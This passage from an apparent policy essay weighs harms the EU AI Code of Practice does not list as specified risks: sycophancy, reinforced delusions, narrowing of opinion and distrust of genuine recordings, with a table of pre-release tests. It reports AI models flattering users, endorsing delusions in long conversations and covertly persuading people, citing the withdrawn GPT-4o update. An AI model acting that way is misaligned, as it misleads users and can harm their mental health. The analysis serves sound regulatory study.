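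Conlon and Schwardmann's results provide some human evidence, though they studied a different question. The convergence they found may reassure people worried about polarisation, but it is also what one would expect if AI advice makes people more alike. Some of the convergence was learning, since the AI improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Accuracy can't be checked in this way for questions of value, such as how much money to share with a stranger. An experiment with one-off decisions also can't show whether a society's opinions become less varied over the years.

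Sycophancy also works against narrowing, because a model that agrees with everyone gives different people different answers. In the same experiment, the less sycophantic model produced more convergence. A developer that trained its model to flatter people less might therefore make its users' opinions more alike, and regulators writing a rule to cover both harms would have to decide which matters more.

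### Trust in genuine evidence

Even if no fake fools anyone, people who know AI can fake a recording may stop believing real ones, and a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a fake recording from Sudan's civil war. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted audio supposedly of the army chief, General al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians. Investigators later found it was AI-generated. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their political views, and some who believed the recording reinterpreted it to fit their views. This suggests that a convincing fake may change fewer minds than people fear. It also suggests that people might dismiss or reinterpret a genuine recording of a war crime in the same way.

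In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), lessons in spotting AI-made images made people better at detecting them without making people worse at recognising real ones. Neither this experiment nor the Sudanese case shows whether trust in genuine evidence has fallen. If a survey found a fall, researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of politics and the press.

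### What the EU code requires

Signatories to the *Code of Practice* must also consider, among other risks, those to public mental health and democratic processes and those from false content, but they decide which are systemic. For each harm, the table lists the nearest example and what a developer could test before release.

| Harm | Nearest example in the code | What a developer could test before release |
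|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Public mental health, if the user's health suffers | How often the model endorses claims or actions that others judge wrong |
| Reinforced delusions | Public mental health | How the model replies to excerpts from real conversations |
| Narrowing of opinion | Democratic processes; freedom of expression and information | How similar its answers are to those of rival models, but not the effect on the public |
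| Loss of trust in genuine evidence | False content; democratic processes | How convincing its fakes are, but not how people treat real recordings |

When deciding whether a risk is systemic, a signatory must take account of its own monitoring data, past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office. If it decides that reinforcement of delusions is systemic, for example, it must assess that risk in full, as it does for manipulation. Otherwise, it only has to describe how it identified risks.

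That decision may well depend on whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, as the AI Act requires. A developer could argue that it isn't, citing DelusionEval, in which some older models behaved worse than newer ones. The AI Office could reply that the most advanced models attract the most users and the longest conversations. That is a sensible point about the size of the harm, but it doesn't show that advanced capabilities cause it.

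A developer that accepts that delusions are a systemic risk could replace an unsuitable capability tier with a more suitable test, such as a limit on how often the model endorses a delusion. The code does not allow this substitution for manipulation, but it leaves the developer to decide whether to apply such a test to delusions.

Incident reporting covers some of these harms. Developers must report serious harm to health, including mental health, even if they had not identified the risk beforehand, and must take the incident into account when they next compile their list. This would cover a user who goes into hospital after months of delusional conversation, but not millions of people who each become slightly overconfident.

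It is unclear whether any signatory has published a report that covers the whole process for one of these four harms, since signatories don't always have to publish even a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic name only the four specified risks in the documents they have published for regulators. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests would be a natural starting point for such a report.

### A legal duty or a matter of product quality

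The first argument for a legal duty is that sycophancy can affect more users than covert persuasion. In the eight-week field experiment, the covert persuader seldom had a chance to influence users, because they rarely raised its subject. A sycophantic model can agree with whatever the user brings up, and this doesn't require a propagandist, a budget or an election. An everyday fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users is therefore more likely than a secret campaign to mislead large numbers of people.

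Developers also choose the reward signals that cause sycophancy, and they can test for it cheaply without putting volunteers at risk. But they may have little commercial reason to do so if Cheng and colleagues are right that people prefer and trust models that flatter them.

European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) proposes a broader listing, with a separate category for civic discourse and electoral processes modelled on the Digital Services Act. The group overlooks the reference to democratic processes among the code's other examples when it objects that the code mentions democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation. It is right, however, that the reference is too vague for a developer to know what to look for. Most of the threats the group wants to add, such as vote suppression, disinformation campaigns and forged election data, involve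 somebody acting deliberately. The exception is the erosion of civic discourse by models that amplify bias and marginalise some voices, so even this proposal would do little about sycophancy or delusions.

Opponents can point out that OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update within days, without an order from a regulator. On this view, sycophancy is a defect like any other, and companies will fix it because it makes their products worse. Where it injures someone, consumer law already applies, and lawsuits over chatbot harm are already under way. The GPT-4o episode supports this view less than it seems to, because the flattery was blatant enough for users to notice. Those users' ratings had helped cause the problem, and a milder version might have stayed in place.

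A better argument against a duty is that experts don't yet understand these harms. More than four-fifths of the researchers in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey predicted that AI advice would increase polarisation, but in the experiment it reduced polarisation. Legislators who relied on those predictions would have written a rule against an effect the experiment didn't find.

A longer list would also be hard to manage. The code gives about a dozen examples of further risks, and making them all specified risks would roughly quadruple the number that every signatory must assess in full. Regulators would also have to decide how much agreement or variety of opinion is healthy, which is an uncomfortable job for a government.

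These objections are strongest for narrowing and loss of trust, which arise from many companies' products at once and which no developer can measure by testing its own model. The objections are much weaker for sycophancy and delusions, where a developer can count the bad replies and change the training. The code could require developers to do this without adding either harm to the list of specified risks. The AI Office can already tell signatories which risks to take into account, and it could ask them to report how often their models endorse delusions in long conversations.
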